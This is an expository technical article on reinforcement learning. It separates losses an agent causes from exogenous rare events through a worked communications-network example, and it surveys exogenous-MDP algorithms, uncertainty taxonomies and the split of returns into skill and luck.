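# Risk in reinforcement learning: outcomes the agent causes and rare events it does not

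## Where the uncertainty in an agent's results comes from

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the results of its own actions. At each step the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many steps it learns to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers have applied the method to robots, self-driving cars, medical treatment and investment, where one bad outcome can outweigh many good ones. Sometimes the agent causes the bad outcome, and sometimes the cause is a rare event that would have happened whatever the agent did. The reward may be the same in both cases, so the reward alone is not enough to tell them apart.

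The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). As the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets it out, an MDP has states, actions and rewards, and a single function ties them together:

$$p(s', r \mid s, a)$$

This is the probability that state $s'$ and reward $r$ come next when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Earlier history has no further effect, so the state has to carry everything about the past that still matters. The agent's side of the model is its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. One run of a policy produces a stream of rewards. The return adds them up, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight:

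$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The return is a random quantity: run the same policy twice and the two totals will generally differ. The value of a state is the average return from it under a given policy,

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s],$$

and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest value.

In this model, the environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will, even a robot's own motors and joints. Something the agent fully understands is still part of the environment if the agent cannot control it. A gripper slipping because the agent moved it too fast is therefore an event in the environment, as is a power cut in the next province.

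### Three losses of the same size

Suppose an agent operates a communications network. Every morning it decides whether to rent a spare link for the day, which costs 0.5, and whether to repair faults in the ordinary way or in a fast mode, which gains 0.5. A power blackout costs 1,000 whatever the agent has chosen. A storm costs 1,000 if the network has no spare link and 100 if it has one. Fast repair can cause a network outage, which costs 1,000. The blackout and the storm each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 per day, and the outage has the same probability on each day of fast repair. The events are independent, and their costs add up.

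Multiplying costs by probabilities gives the expected cost per day:

| Choices for the day | Blackout | Storm and link | Fast repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link, ordinary repair | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Link, ordinary repair | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| No link, fast repair | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Link, fast repair | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

With the link, a storm costs 0.1 a day on average and the rent adds 0.5, for a total of 0.6, compared with 1.0 without the link. Fast repair gains 0.5 and loses 1.0 on average, a net loss of 0.5. The blackout adds 1.0 to every row, so removing its column lowers every total equally and cannot change the ranking. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves this for a class of MDPs. The agent should therefore prepare for the storm, avoid the outage and ignore the blackout when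 choosing what to do. Whoever pays the bills still has to set aside 1.0 a day for the blackout.

The storm is harder to classify. The agent has no more influence over the weather than over the grid, but one of its choices reduces the damage by 90%. That choice changes the agent's exposure, which is how much damage an event does when it occurs. Earlier actions can affect exposure even when they don't affect the event's probability.

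In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) describe an agent that plans a telecommunications network between ten North American cities. Each link fails with probability 1/1460 a day, or about once in four years. Any single failure splits a network that has just enough links to connect every city, so such a network would be adequate only if links never failed. Undelivered traffic brings heavy penalties. Frank and colleagues count something as a rare event only if it happens independently of the agent's current action and substantially changes the policy's value. A link failure therefore qualifies in a network with no redundancy, but may not in one with spare links.

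An agent's average cost also takes a long time to approach its expected cost. In the small example, the chance that a year passes without a storm is $0.999^{365}$, about 69%, and in such a year renting the link costs 182.5 and saves nothing. The worst of the four policies is to use fast repair every day and never rent the link. In about 48% of years, an agent with this policy would meet neither storm nor outage and would finish the year 365 ahead of an agent with the best policy.

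### Why two runs of the same policy differ

The probability of a whole run $\tau$, from its first state to its last, is a product:

$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

At each step, the factor $\pi$ is the agent's own policy. A policy may be random, often on purpose, because an agent that never tries anything new learns little. If the network agent picks fast repair at random on one morning in twenty, its random choices cause part of the spread in its return.

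The factor $p$ belongs to the environment, and it combines the effects of the agent's action with events that would happen anyway. If an agent chooses fast repair and no link, $p$ contains three losses of 1,000, each with probability 1 in 1,000, and doesn't show which of them the agent could have avoided. Only a comparison of the entries for different actions shows this. Ordinary repair eliminates the outage, the link reduces the loss from the storm, and neither changes the blackout.

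The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the next state as a fixed function of the state, the action and a random noise term, $s_{t+1} = W(s_t, a_t, \varepsilon_t)$. Because all the environment's randomness is in the noise term, one can hold the noise fixed, change the action and compare the results. A process is exogenous if it runs the same course under every such change, and an outcome is agent-caused if it would not have occurred, or would have been less likely, had the agent acted differently.

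The product has no factor for the agent's ignorance, because it uses the true probabilities, which a learning agent usually does not have. If the agent cannot tell whether fast repair causes an outage once in 1,000 days or once in 10,000, its forecast of the return covers a wider range, but the network fails just as often. Ignorance affects the actual return only through the actions that the agent picks because of it. For example, fast repair would be worth 0.4 a day at one outage in 10,000 days, and an agent that wrongly believed in that rate would choose it.

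### Risk, uncertainty and lack of knowledge

Older ways of dividing up uncertainty cut across the line between agent-caused and exogenous events. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where the distribution of results over a group of similar instances is known, either by calculation or from past statistics. Where a situation is too nearly unique to belong to such a group, Knight spoke of "uncertainty", which later writers call Knightian uncertainty. The odds for dice can be calculated and fire insurance rests on statistics, but a manufacturer thinking of expanding a factory has neither to go on and acts on an estimate. The distinction matters in practice because a business can pool measurable risks and turn the losses into a fixed cost, such as the 1.0 a day for blackouts.

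An agent can face either risk in Knight's sense or Knightian uncertainty, whether or not it causes the event. For example, the agent has no influence over blackouts. They are a risk when there are decades of records behind them, but a blackout from a cause that nobody has seen before is closer to Knightian uncertainty. The agent does cause the outage if its fast repair of a network goes wrong. That outage is a risk if thousands of networks already use the repair tool, and a case of Knightian uncertainty if the tool is brand new.

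Knight came close to the other distinction. Knight wrote that to act sensibly, we must infer both what the future would have been without our interference and how our action will change it. Forecasting blackouts requires only the first inference. Estimating the loss from a storm requires both, because the weather determines the probability and the link determines the damage.

Machine-learning researchers more often speak of aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) and epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge). The usual criterion, around which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, organised their survey, is whether more information would help. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains however much the agent learns, and epistemic uncertainty is the part that learning can reduce. The network supplies an example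 for every combination:

| | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-caused | Whether today's fast repair ends in an outage | How often fast repair ends in an outage |
| Exogenous | Whether a storm comes today | How often storms come |

*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces aleatoric uncertainty in reinforcement learning to random rewards, random transitions and the randomness of the policy. This puts the agent's deliberate experiments in the same class as external events such as the weather. Epistemic uncertainty differs from Knightian uncertainty, in which no single probability distribution is justified. An agent may not know how often storms occur and still hold a single, well-justified probability distribution over the storm rate.

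Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic also depends on the observer. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random in an ordinary model but largely predictable in one that includes the coin's full physical state. Similarly, uncertainty about tomorrow's storm is aleatoric for an agent that sees only the calendar and partly epistemic for one that could consult a forecast. The storm is exogenous for both agents, because consulting a forecast doesn't change the weather.

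Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that researchers use each of the two words for several distinct quantities. They propose starting from the decision and measuring uncertainty by the loss an agent expects from the action that is best given its beliefs. This suits the network well. The link is worthwhile if storms come more often than once in 1,800 days, and fast repair is worthwhile if outages come less often than once in 2,000, so better estimates of those rates could change what the agent does. No blackout rate would change its choice, so although the agent may be very unsure of that rate, a better estimate would not help it choose.

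An agent's uncertainty also depends on where its data come from, which the agent can influence. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that more of the usual data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. In its example, a hidden fair coin fixes the label at one location, but every training example comes from another location, where the labels don't depend on the coin. No number of these examples would reduce the uncertainty about the first location's label, but a single observation there would remove it.

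The outage case is similar. An agent that always repairs in the ordinary way could run the network for a century and learn nothing about the danger of fast repair, though every day would add to its record of blackouts and storms. The similarity is limited because one day of fast repair provides very little evidence about a probability near 1 in 1,000. Even after 1,000 such days, there is a 37% chance that no outage has happened. Young also covers noisy cases where a small share of the data comes from the informative place. The number of examples needed in those cases grows in inverse proportion to that share. An agent that tries fast repair on one day in twenty will take about twenty times as long to gather the same evidence as one that uses it every day.

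### Definitions of risk in safe reinforcement learning

Safe reinforcement learning aims to keep agents out of dangerous situations, both during and after learning. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) selected 72 papers on the subject from January 2017 to August 2022 and proposed general definitions of risk to fit them. The definitions are based on transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. A transition's utility is its reward plus the utility of the next state.

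A set of transitions is a *domain risk* if, for every transition in it, the same action in the same state could have led to a better transition outside the set. Such a transition is bad luck, given the action. The set of all transitions that a policy can produce is a *policy risk* if at least one of them is worse than some transition that another action could have produced from the same state. A set of transitions is an *exploration risk* if every transition in it has a utility below some threshold and follows from a state and action that the agent does not yet know well.

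None of these definitions identifies the events that are independent of the agent's action. The blackout, the storm loss and the outage are all domain risks, because the same choices end without a loss on nearly any other day. Even the best policy is a policy risk because of its blackout days. An uneventful day without the link would have been better than a blackout with it, and the definition does not depend on whether giving up the link would have prevented the blackout. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues remark that policy risks occur in any non-trivial problem, and leave them out of their counts. Exploration risk fails for a different reason, which is that it defines the agent's confidence for each combination of state and action. After a century of ordinary repair, the blackout would become an exploration risk again on the first day of fast repair, even though the long record of blackouts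 would be just as informative as before. Identifying exogenous events requires comparing the probability of the same event under different actions, which none of the definitions does.

The mapping also labels each risk by its source. Of 178 risk factors in the 72 papers, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues trace 11 to the agent itself, 16 to other actors such as drivers, and 151 to the environment. They assign the label by judging what in the outside world is mainly to blame, so a hole that the agent walks into counts as environmental. The 151 therefore include many losses that the agent could have avoided, and the figure is not an estimate of how common exogenous risks are.

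The reviewers found that in 112 cases the bad transition is certain once the agent takes the relevant action in the relevant state. Only 4 risk factors have a probability between 1% and 10%, and none has a probability below 1%, the range in which all three of the network's disasters lie. The reviewers could not determine a frequency for another 35, which may include a few very rare events. The counts also leave out the 2008 paper by Frank and colleagues, which is entirely about rare events, because it falls outside the search window.

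## Separating what the agent can influence from what it cannot

Comparing actions one by one would be a slow way to find out which events are exogenous, so researchers often build the answer into the model. An exogenous MDP is an MDP whose state has an exogenous part $x$ and an endogenous part $e$, with transition probabilities that split into two factors:

$$P(e', x' \mid e, x, a) = P(x' \mid x)\; P(e' \mid e, x, a)$$

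In the first factor, the next exogenous state $x'$ depends only on the current one, $x$, and not on the action $a$ or the endogenous state $e$. If $e$ could affect $x'$, the agent could influence the exogenous state in two steps, by changing $e$ first. The exogenous state can still affect the endogenous state, because $x$ appears in the second factor.

*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) gives the example of a reservoir. A controller releases an amount of water $a_t$ through a dam, and the water level becomes $l_{t+1} = l_t + q_t - a_t$, where $q_t$ is the natural inflow. The controller influences the level, which is endogenous, but not the inflow, which depends on the weather and is exogenous. In another example, a small investor buys $a_t$ shares at price $p_t$. The investor's holding becomes $u_{t+1} = u_t + a_t$ and their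 cash becomes $c_{t+1} = c_t - a_t p_t$. The price affects the cash, but the orders are too small to affect the price.

Closely related variables can fall on opposite sides of the split. In an office building with an elevator, the arrival of passengers at each floor is exogenous, but the length of the queue is endogenous because the elevator takes people out of it. In the communications network, the weather and the power grid are exogenous, while the spare link and the condition of the network are endogenous.

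### Removing a reward that the agent cannot change

Suppose the reward is a sum of an exogenous term $r_{exo}(x)$ and an endogenous term $r_{end}(e, x, a)$. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then also a sum:

$$V_\pi(e_0, x_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{exo}(x_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{end}(e_t, x_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Summing the transition formula over all values of $e'$ gives $P(x' \mid x)$, which doesn't depend on the action. The sequence $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ therefore has the same probabilities under every policy. The first expectation is then also the same, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best. This is why the network agent can ignore blackouts. The proof relies on writing the expected return as a sum of separate expectations, which generally isn't possible for objectives that give bad outcomes extra weight.

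Removing outcomes the agent cannot influence from the reward makes estimates of a policy's value less noisy. An agent often estimates this value by averaging the returns of many runs, and the number of runs it needs for a given accuracy grows with the variance of the return. With the link and ordinary repair, the network's daily cost has a variance of about 1,009, of which the blackout contributes 999. Removing the blackout from the reward would cut the standard bound on the number of days needed by 99%.

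Removal can also backfire. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* shows that it lowers the variance exactly when

$$\mathrm{Var}(G_{exo}) > -2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G_{exo}, G_{end}),$$

where $G_{exo}$ and $G_{end}$ are the two parts of the return. The storm shows how the condition can fail. Because the link reduces the cost of a storm, there is more than one way to divide that cost. One could count the full 1,000 as exogenous and credit the link with a gain of 900, or count only the unavoidable 100 as exogenous and charge an agent without the link another 900. Both divisions are valid, and they leave different amounts of noise:

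| Variance of the daily storm cost | With link | Without link |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 10 | 999 |
| 1,000 per storm removed | 809 | 0 |
| 100 per storm removed | 0 | 809 |

With the link in place, removing the full 1,000 raises the variance from 10 to 809, because the exogenous loss and the link's gain had nearly cancelled each other.

The same paper tested removing the exogenous reward on data from a mobile phone network with 105 cells. The agent set the signal strength at which phones could switch to another frequency band, and lost reward in proportion to the share of users with low bandwidth. That share depends heavily on the number of people using the network, which the agent cannot control. With the exogenous reward removed, Q-learning (a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state) converged in 165 steps. With the full reward, Q-learning had achieved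 73% of the improvement by then and needed another 90 steps for the rest. In a synthetic problem that violated the variance condition, an agent that received the true endogenous reward learned more slowly than one that received the full reward, as the theory predicts.

### Why a storm forecast has to stay in the state

An exogenous variable can be useful even if it carries no reward of its own. Suppose a weather service issues a warning on 1 morning in 100, and every storm comes on a day with a warning. Storms then occur on 10% of warning days. Renting the link costs 0.5 a day and saves 90 on average on warning days, but nothing on other days. An agent that rents the link only after a warning pays an average of 0.105 a day for storms and rent together, compared with 0.6 if it always rents and 1.0 if it never does. The agent cannot influence the warnings, but removing them from its state would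 raise its average cost by almost 0.5 a day.

Removing an exogenous reward and removing an exogenous variable are therefore separate steps, and the second needs a stronger assumption. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) makes that assumption: exogenous variables affect neither the reward nor the endogenous variables. Birds flying over a forest trail fit this model, and a walker can safely ignore them, but a storm that damages the network does not fit it.

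Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) criticize both of these earlier papers in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, arguing that filtering out the exogenous process can produce worse policies. This is a good reason not to use the 2022 model for storms. The objection applies less to the 2018 method, which subtracts the exogenous reward but keeps $x$ in the endogenous value function. Every agent in the 2018 experiments observed the full state.

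### Learning exogenous dynamics without exploration

A learning agent normally has to explore, which means trying actions that look inferior in case they turn out to be better. The exogenous part of the state needs no exploration, because the weather record grows whether or not the agent rents the link. The difference is visible in the estimates that an agent makes by counting:

$$\hat P(x' \mid x) = \frac{\text{times } x' \text{ followed } x}{\text{visits to } x} \qquad\qquad \hat P(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{\text{times } s' \text{ followed } a \text{ in } s}{\text{times the agent took } a \text{ in } s}$$

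The agent's choices affect the denominator on the right but not the one on the left. Data about a rare event still arrive slowly, since no policy makes storms more frequent, but the agent doesn't have to give anything up to collect the data.

Companies already rely on some data being unaffected by the agent's decisions. Maggiar (2026), in *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching*, describes work at Amazon on policies that decide how much of each product to order. The method tests a policy by replaying historical sequences, which is valid only if the sequences would have been the same under a different ordering policy. For example, if empty shelves drive customers away for good, recorded demand doesn't show what demand would have been under a policy that keeps more stock.

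Maran and colleagues turn the idea into two algorithms. Exogenous-Aware Value Iteration (ExAVI) assumes that the agent already knows the reward function and the controllable dynamics $P(e' \mid e, x, a)$. After each episode, a run of fixed length, it does the following:

1. It updates the counts for $\hat P(x' \mid x)$.
2. It multiplies this estimate by the known controllable dynamics to get a model of the whole system.
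3. It computes the best policy for that model, working backwards from the last step, and follows that policy in the next episode.

UCBVI, the standard algorithm for comparison, estimates the full transition function and adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions. ExAVI has no bonus because the only uncertainty is about $x$, and no action reduces it faster than any other.

Exogenous-Aware Q-Learning (ExAQ) learns action values without modeling the exogenous process. At each step, ordinary Q-learning updates only the entry in its value table for the state and action that just occurred. When ExAQ observes a change from $x$ to $x'$, it updates the entries that combine $x$ with every endogenous state and every action. It can do this because the known dynamics determine what each action would have led to. A single storm would therefore inform its estimates for days with the link and days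 without it.

Maran and colleagues compare the algorithms by regret, the reward that an agent loses by having to learn, relative to an agent that follows the best policy from the start. Let $S_x$ and $S_e$ be the numbers of exogenous and endogenous states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the length of an episode and $K$ the number of episodes. Without constants, logarithms and lower-order terms, the upper bounds are:

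| Algorithm | Bound on regret |
|---|---|
| UCBVI | $H^2\sqrt{S_x S_e A K}$ |
| ExAVI | $H^2\sqrt{S_x K}$ |
| Q-learning with bonuses | $\sqrt{H^5 S_x S_e A K}$ |
| ExAQ | $\sqrt{H^5 S_x K}$ |

Both new bounds are smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{S_e A}$. In one experiment, an agent holds between 0 and 100 shares and picks its next holding from the same range, so that factor is 101.

The remaining dependence on $S_x$ is unavoidable. To prove this, Maran and colleagues construct a problem in which the agent faces one of many exogenous states, drawn at random, and bets on which of two outcomes will follow. Each state has its own slight bias towards one outcome, so what the agent learns in one state is useless in the others. In the worst case, any algorithm's regret is at least a constant times $\sqrt{S_x K}$. This lower bound matches the upper bounds in its dependence on $S_x$ and $K$, but a gap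 remains in the dependence on the episode length $H$.

In one experiment, a taxi carries passengers around a 5-by-5 grid where traffic blocks each of three central squares 30% of the time. ExAVI found the best policy within the first few episodes, while UCBVI needed thousands to get close. In a small elevator problem, ExAVI reached a return of about 350 almost immediately, while UCBVI levelled off at about 250. Ordinary Q-learning took nearly 3,000 episodes to match what ExAQ achieved in its first few.

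In the share-trading experiment, the agent had 100 shares to sell, and there were 1,000 possible prices. ExAQ converged within 10 to 100 episodes. PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, eventually earned a similar return but was unstable during training. It sold nearly all its shares in the first 25 steps, whereas ExAQ spread its sales over about 90.

These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of separating what the agent can influence from what it cannot, because the new algorithms started with the rules for moving the taxi or changing the shareholding, while the standard algorithms had to learn them. A UCBVI agent that also knew the taxi's movement rules would presumably have done much better.

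### When the agent does not know its own effects

It is reasonable to assume that the controllable dynamics are known for a shareholding, which changes by the number of shares traded. The assumption is much less reasonable for fast repair in the communications network. The probability that fast repair causes an outage is part of $P(e' \mid e, x, a)$, so it would have to be given to ExAVI from the start. Maran and colleagues suggest learning the controllable dynamics alongside the exogenous ones, but their guarantees do not cover that case.

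Liang and colleagues prove that pure exploitation, in which the agent always takes the action that currently looks best, can fail when the controllable dynamics or the rewards are unknown. For any such algorithm, there is a problem of this kind in which regret, the total reward lost relative to the best policy, grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

For example, suppose fast repair causes an outage only once in 10,000 days, which makes it worthwhile, but the first outage comes in the first week. An agent that relies on its observed frequencies would stop using fast repair and never collect the data that could correct its estimate, so it would miss a gain of 0.4 a day indefinitely. Bad luck with early storms would not have this lasting effect.

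When the agent knows the rewards and its own effects, Liang and colleagues show that pure exploitation is enough, even in problems with too many states to store their values in a table. Their algorithm, LSVI-PE, evaluates the *post-decision state*, the situation after the agent acts but before the next exogenous change. For a battery used to trade electricity, this is the charge level after buying or selling and before the next price arrives. The algorithm approximates the value of that level as a weighted sum of $d$ features, with separate weights for each exogenous state. It fits the weights at $N$ representative levels, called anchors, and then acts greedily.

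The difficulty in proving that this works is that a greedy agent may never visit the states that the best policy would visit. Liang and colleagues get around it by imagining the best policy facing the same sequence of prices that the agent actually saw. The error in the agent's estimates along that imagined path depends only on how well it has learned the price process, for which it has data. The resulting bound on regret is

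$$\Big(\sqrt{N/\lambda_0} + \sqrt{d}\Big)\, S_x H \sqrt{K}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\lambda_0$ measures how well the anchors distinguish the features. The number of endogenous states and actions does not appear, so both can be continuous. The guarantee requires assumptions about how the features change from one step to the next. If the features cannot represent the true values, the bound gains a term proportional to $K$, and the agent may keep losing a little in every episode. In a simulated storage problem, LSVI-PE outperformed a version with exploration bonuses at all three episode lengths tested.

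### Finding the split in data

Engineers can often name the exogenous variables. When they can't, an algorithm has to find them from records of states, actions and next states. The algorithms in the 2018 paper look for combinations of state variables, $x$, that satisfy the definition directly, so that given the current $x$, the next $x$ is unrelated to both the action and the rest of the state. The global algorithm measures this relationship by partial correlation (the correlation that remains after allowing for other variables) and looks for the largest set of combinations that keeps it below a threshold. A faster stepwise algorithm adds one combination at a time. While searching, it checks only for a relationship with the action, so it can pick up variables that the agent influences indirectly, through the endogenous state. A second check, against the endogenous state, is meant to reject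 them.

Once it has found $x$, the method fits a linear regression that predicts the reward from $x$, and trains the agent on the remainder. If $x$ really is exogenous, subtracting any fixed function of it changes every policy's value by the same amount, so a poor fit may leave extra noise but cannot change how the policies rank. Including the wrong variables in $x$, however, can change the ranking. In a test with 15 exogenous and 15 endogenous variables mixed together, both algorithms led to much faster learning than training on the full reward did.

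Efroni and colleagues (2022) explain why it is hard to be certain which variables an agent can influence. The agent's influence on a variable may be too small to detect, or it may appear only in states that take deliberate planning to reach. The agent's own policy can also create misleading patterns. If an agent rents the link only after storm warnings, every storm in its records will fall on a day with a link, as if links caused storms. Correcting this false impression requires comparing days with the same forecast.

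The ExoRL algorithm builds up a set of variables that it can confirm as endogenous, without having to classify every variable. The set is large enough for the algorithm to reach every endogenous state about as often as possible. The amount of data it needs grows with the number of endogenous states, but only with the logarithm of the total number of variables. With 50 yes-or-no variables of which the agent controls 5, there are about $10^{15}$ states in all and only 32 endogenous ones.

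Rare consequences weaken this guarantee. The amount of data ExoRL requires includes a factor of $1/\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is a lower bound on the probability of reaching any endogenous state that the agent can reach. If fast repair causes an outage once in 1,000 days, and the outage counts as a state, then $\eta$ is at most 0.001 and the factor is at least a million.

When the agent observes camera images, it must also infer the variables from the pixels. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, use the example of an agent walking past a pond with ducks. A method that learns to tell real transitions from fake ones may create a separate state for every arrangement of the ducks. A method that only predicts the last action from two consecutive images ignores the ducks, but it can also merge places that the agent needs to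 tell apart. Their algorithm instead trains a classifier to predict which whole sequence of actions led to an image. If the classifier cannot distinguish two sequences, they probably led to the same endogenous state, and the algorithm discards one of them. The algorithm is guaranteed to work when the agent's actions have nearly deterministic effects. Like the 2022 model, this approach assumes that exogenous variables don't matter to the task, so it would also ignore a storm warning in the image.

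The problem is harder when the actions are not recorded. Some robotics researchers train models on ordinary video by having them infer a "latent action" that explains the change from one frame to the next. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* that these inferred actions also encode background changes, because the model has to reproduce the next frame and the inferred action is its only source of information about what changed in the background. In one test, the researchers replaced the next frame with one showing a different-looking robot making the same motion. The model's prediction then resembled the substituted frame, which means that the inferred action contained information about the robot's appearance. A small number of action labels helps, as does an image encoder that is less sensitive to the background.

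### What a wrong split costs

Even the standard examples are only approximately exogenous. Maran and colleagues note that a reservoir's net inflow includes evaporation, which depends on the water's surface area and therefore on past releases. They consider treating net inflow as exogenous sound for reservoirs with nearly vertical walls and little evaporation. Otherwise, one can keep rainfall exogenous and move evaporation into the equation for the water level.

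A similar repair sometimes works for a trader large enough to move prices. Maran and colleagues cite a result by the finance researchers Almgren and Chriss that, under mild assumptions, the reward can account for the trader's effect on the price, while the underlying price process remains exogenous. In the share-trading experiment, the reward therefore includes a cost that grows with the square of the number of shares sold in a step. The repair requires a good model of the trader's effect. If other traders notice a large sale and start selling too, later prices will fall in a way that a fixed cost formula may miss. An agent trained on historical prices would then sell too much at once, because those prices do not react to its orders.

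The most dangerous error is to classify a hazard as exogenous when the agent influences it. Suppose again that outages are rare enough for fast repair to gain 0.4 a day, but that the repair equipment also strains the local power grid and doubles the probability of a blackout, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The extra blackouts reduce reward by an average of 1.0 a day, so fast repair loses 0.6 a day overall. An agent that has removed blackout losses from its reward will still choose fast repair every day, however many blackouts occur.

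Detecting the mistake from data would take more than 60 years, because the difference in blackout rates would reach two standard errors only after about 12,000 days of each kind of repair. The threshold in the 2018 experiments would miss it even with unlimited data. If the agent used fast repair on half of all days, the correlation between fast repair and blackouts would be about 0.013. The test uses the squared correlation, which would be about 0.0002, far below the threshold of 0.05. The threshold ignores the size of the loss, so the test can miss a weak influence on an event that causes a very large loss.

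The opposite error, treating an exogenous event as something the agent might influence, mostly slows learning. An agent that keeps separate storm records for each of its four combinations of choices has, on average, a quarter as much data for each. It may avoid fast repair for years because two storms happened to come on days when it chose fast repair. But if it keeps trying all four combinations, its estimates will converge on the same storm rate and the false association will disappear. So when it is unclear whether the agent influences a damaging event, it is usually safer to leave the event's losses in the reward.

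## Dividing an outcome between the agent's choice and chance

An agent whose reward includes the losses from a damaging event still has to work out how much of a bad outcome its own choices caused. This is part of the credit assignment problem, which is to determine how much each action contributed to later rewards. In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) solve one version of it exactly by dividing the return of any single run into a part due to the agent's actions and a part due to chance.

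### Skill and luck

The division relies on the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in the same state:

$$A_\pi(s, a) = Q_\pi(s, a) - V_\pi(s)$$

Here $Q_\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards.

Suppose first that nothing in the environment is random. An action's expected return is then its reward plus the discounted value of the one state it leads to, so

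$$A_\pi(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1}) - V_\pi(s_t).$$

When one adds up the discounted advantages over a whole run, the value of every state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel and leave

$$\sum_t \gamma^t A_\pi(s_t, a_t) = G - V_\pi(s_0).$$

In such an environment, the agent's actions account for the entire difference between the return $G$ and the starting value.

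In a random environment the terms no longer cancel completely. The advantage contains the average value of all possible next states, but the run continues from only one of them. The difference is

$$B_t = V_\pi(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V_\pi(s') \mid s_t, a_t],$$

and including it gives the full decomposition:

$$G = V_\pi(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma^t A_\pi(s_t, a_t) + \sum_t \gamma^{t+1} B_t$$

Pan and Schölkopf interpret $B_t$ by treating nature as a second agent that picks the next state after each action according to fixed probabilities. $B_t$ is the advantage of nature's move. In this interpretation, $A_\pi$ measures the agent's skill and $B_t$ measures its luck. $B_t$ averages zero over nature's possible moves, so no policy can be lucky on average.

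Take a bet that costs 1 and pays 10 with probability 0.2. Betting earns $-1 + 0.2 \times 10 = 1$ on average. An agent that bets half the time, and otherwise gets nothing, has a starting value of 0.5. Without discounting, the possible runs are:

| Run | Starting value | Skill | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet and win | 0.5 | +0.5 | +8 | 9 |
| Bet and lose | 0.5 | +0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| No bet | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

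The agent gets the same score for skill whether it wins or loses. This requires the model to represent winning and losing as different next states, worth 10 and 0, because the formula uses only the expected reward of each action.

An agent can estimate all three quantities from recorded runs, even runs of a different policy, by choosing values that make the equation hold as closely as possible. The skill terms must average to zero over the policy's actions, and the luck terms must average to zero over the next states. Enforcing the luck condition requires the transition probabilities, so Pan and Schölkopf train an additional model to approximate them.

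They tested the method on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, some of which involve chance. In the games without chance, leaving out the luck terms made no difference, but leaving out both the skill and luck terms lowered scores a lot. In the games with chance, the full method did best, followed by the version without luck terms and then the version with neither. Tree Backup, an older method for learning from another policy's data, reached similar scores in the games without chance, but did only slightly better than the version with neither in the games with chance.

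### Why a blackout and an outage get the same luck score

The three disasters in the communications network are independent and their costs add up, so each has its own luck score. A blackout and an outage after fast repair each cost 1,000 and had an expected cost of 1.0, so each has a luck score of −999. If the agent uses fast repair half the time, choosing it has a skill score of −0.25, whether or not an outage occurs that day.

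This is a sensible basis for learning, because the expected cost makes fast repair a bad choice. But it doesn't show whether the agent brought the network down.

Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, study how outcomes vary over many plays of a game. They calculate the share of the variance that chance events explain on their own, after averaging over the players' choices. For professional poker players facing the program DeepStack, this share was typically between 0% and 2% per hand. Most of the variance came from the players' own random choices and from how those choices combined with the cards, so the small share doesn't mean that the cards hardly matter.

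This calculation partly separates the network's losses. Chance alone explains all the variance due to blackouts. If the agent picks fast repair at random on half of all days, chance alone explains only half the variance due to fast repair, and the choice alone explains about 0.01%. The interaction between the two explains the rest, because an outage requires both fast repair and bad luck. These figures describe many days, so they cannot explain a particular loss.

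Explaining a particular loss requires a counterfactual: would it have occurred if the agent had acted differently and all the noise had been the same? Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard procedure. One infers the noise from what happened, changes the action, and works out the new result. If blackouts and storms run the same course whatever the agent does, the results for the network are:

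| Loss of 1,000 | Luck score | Loss that another choice would have avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout | −999 | 0 |
| Storm without the link | −999 | 900 |
| Outage after fast repair | −999 | 1,000 |

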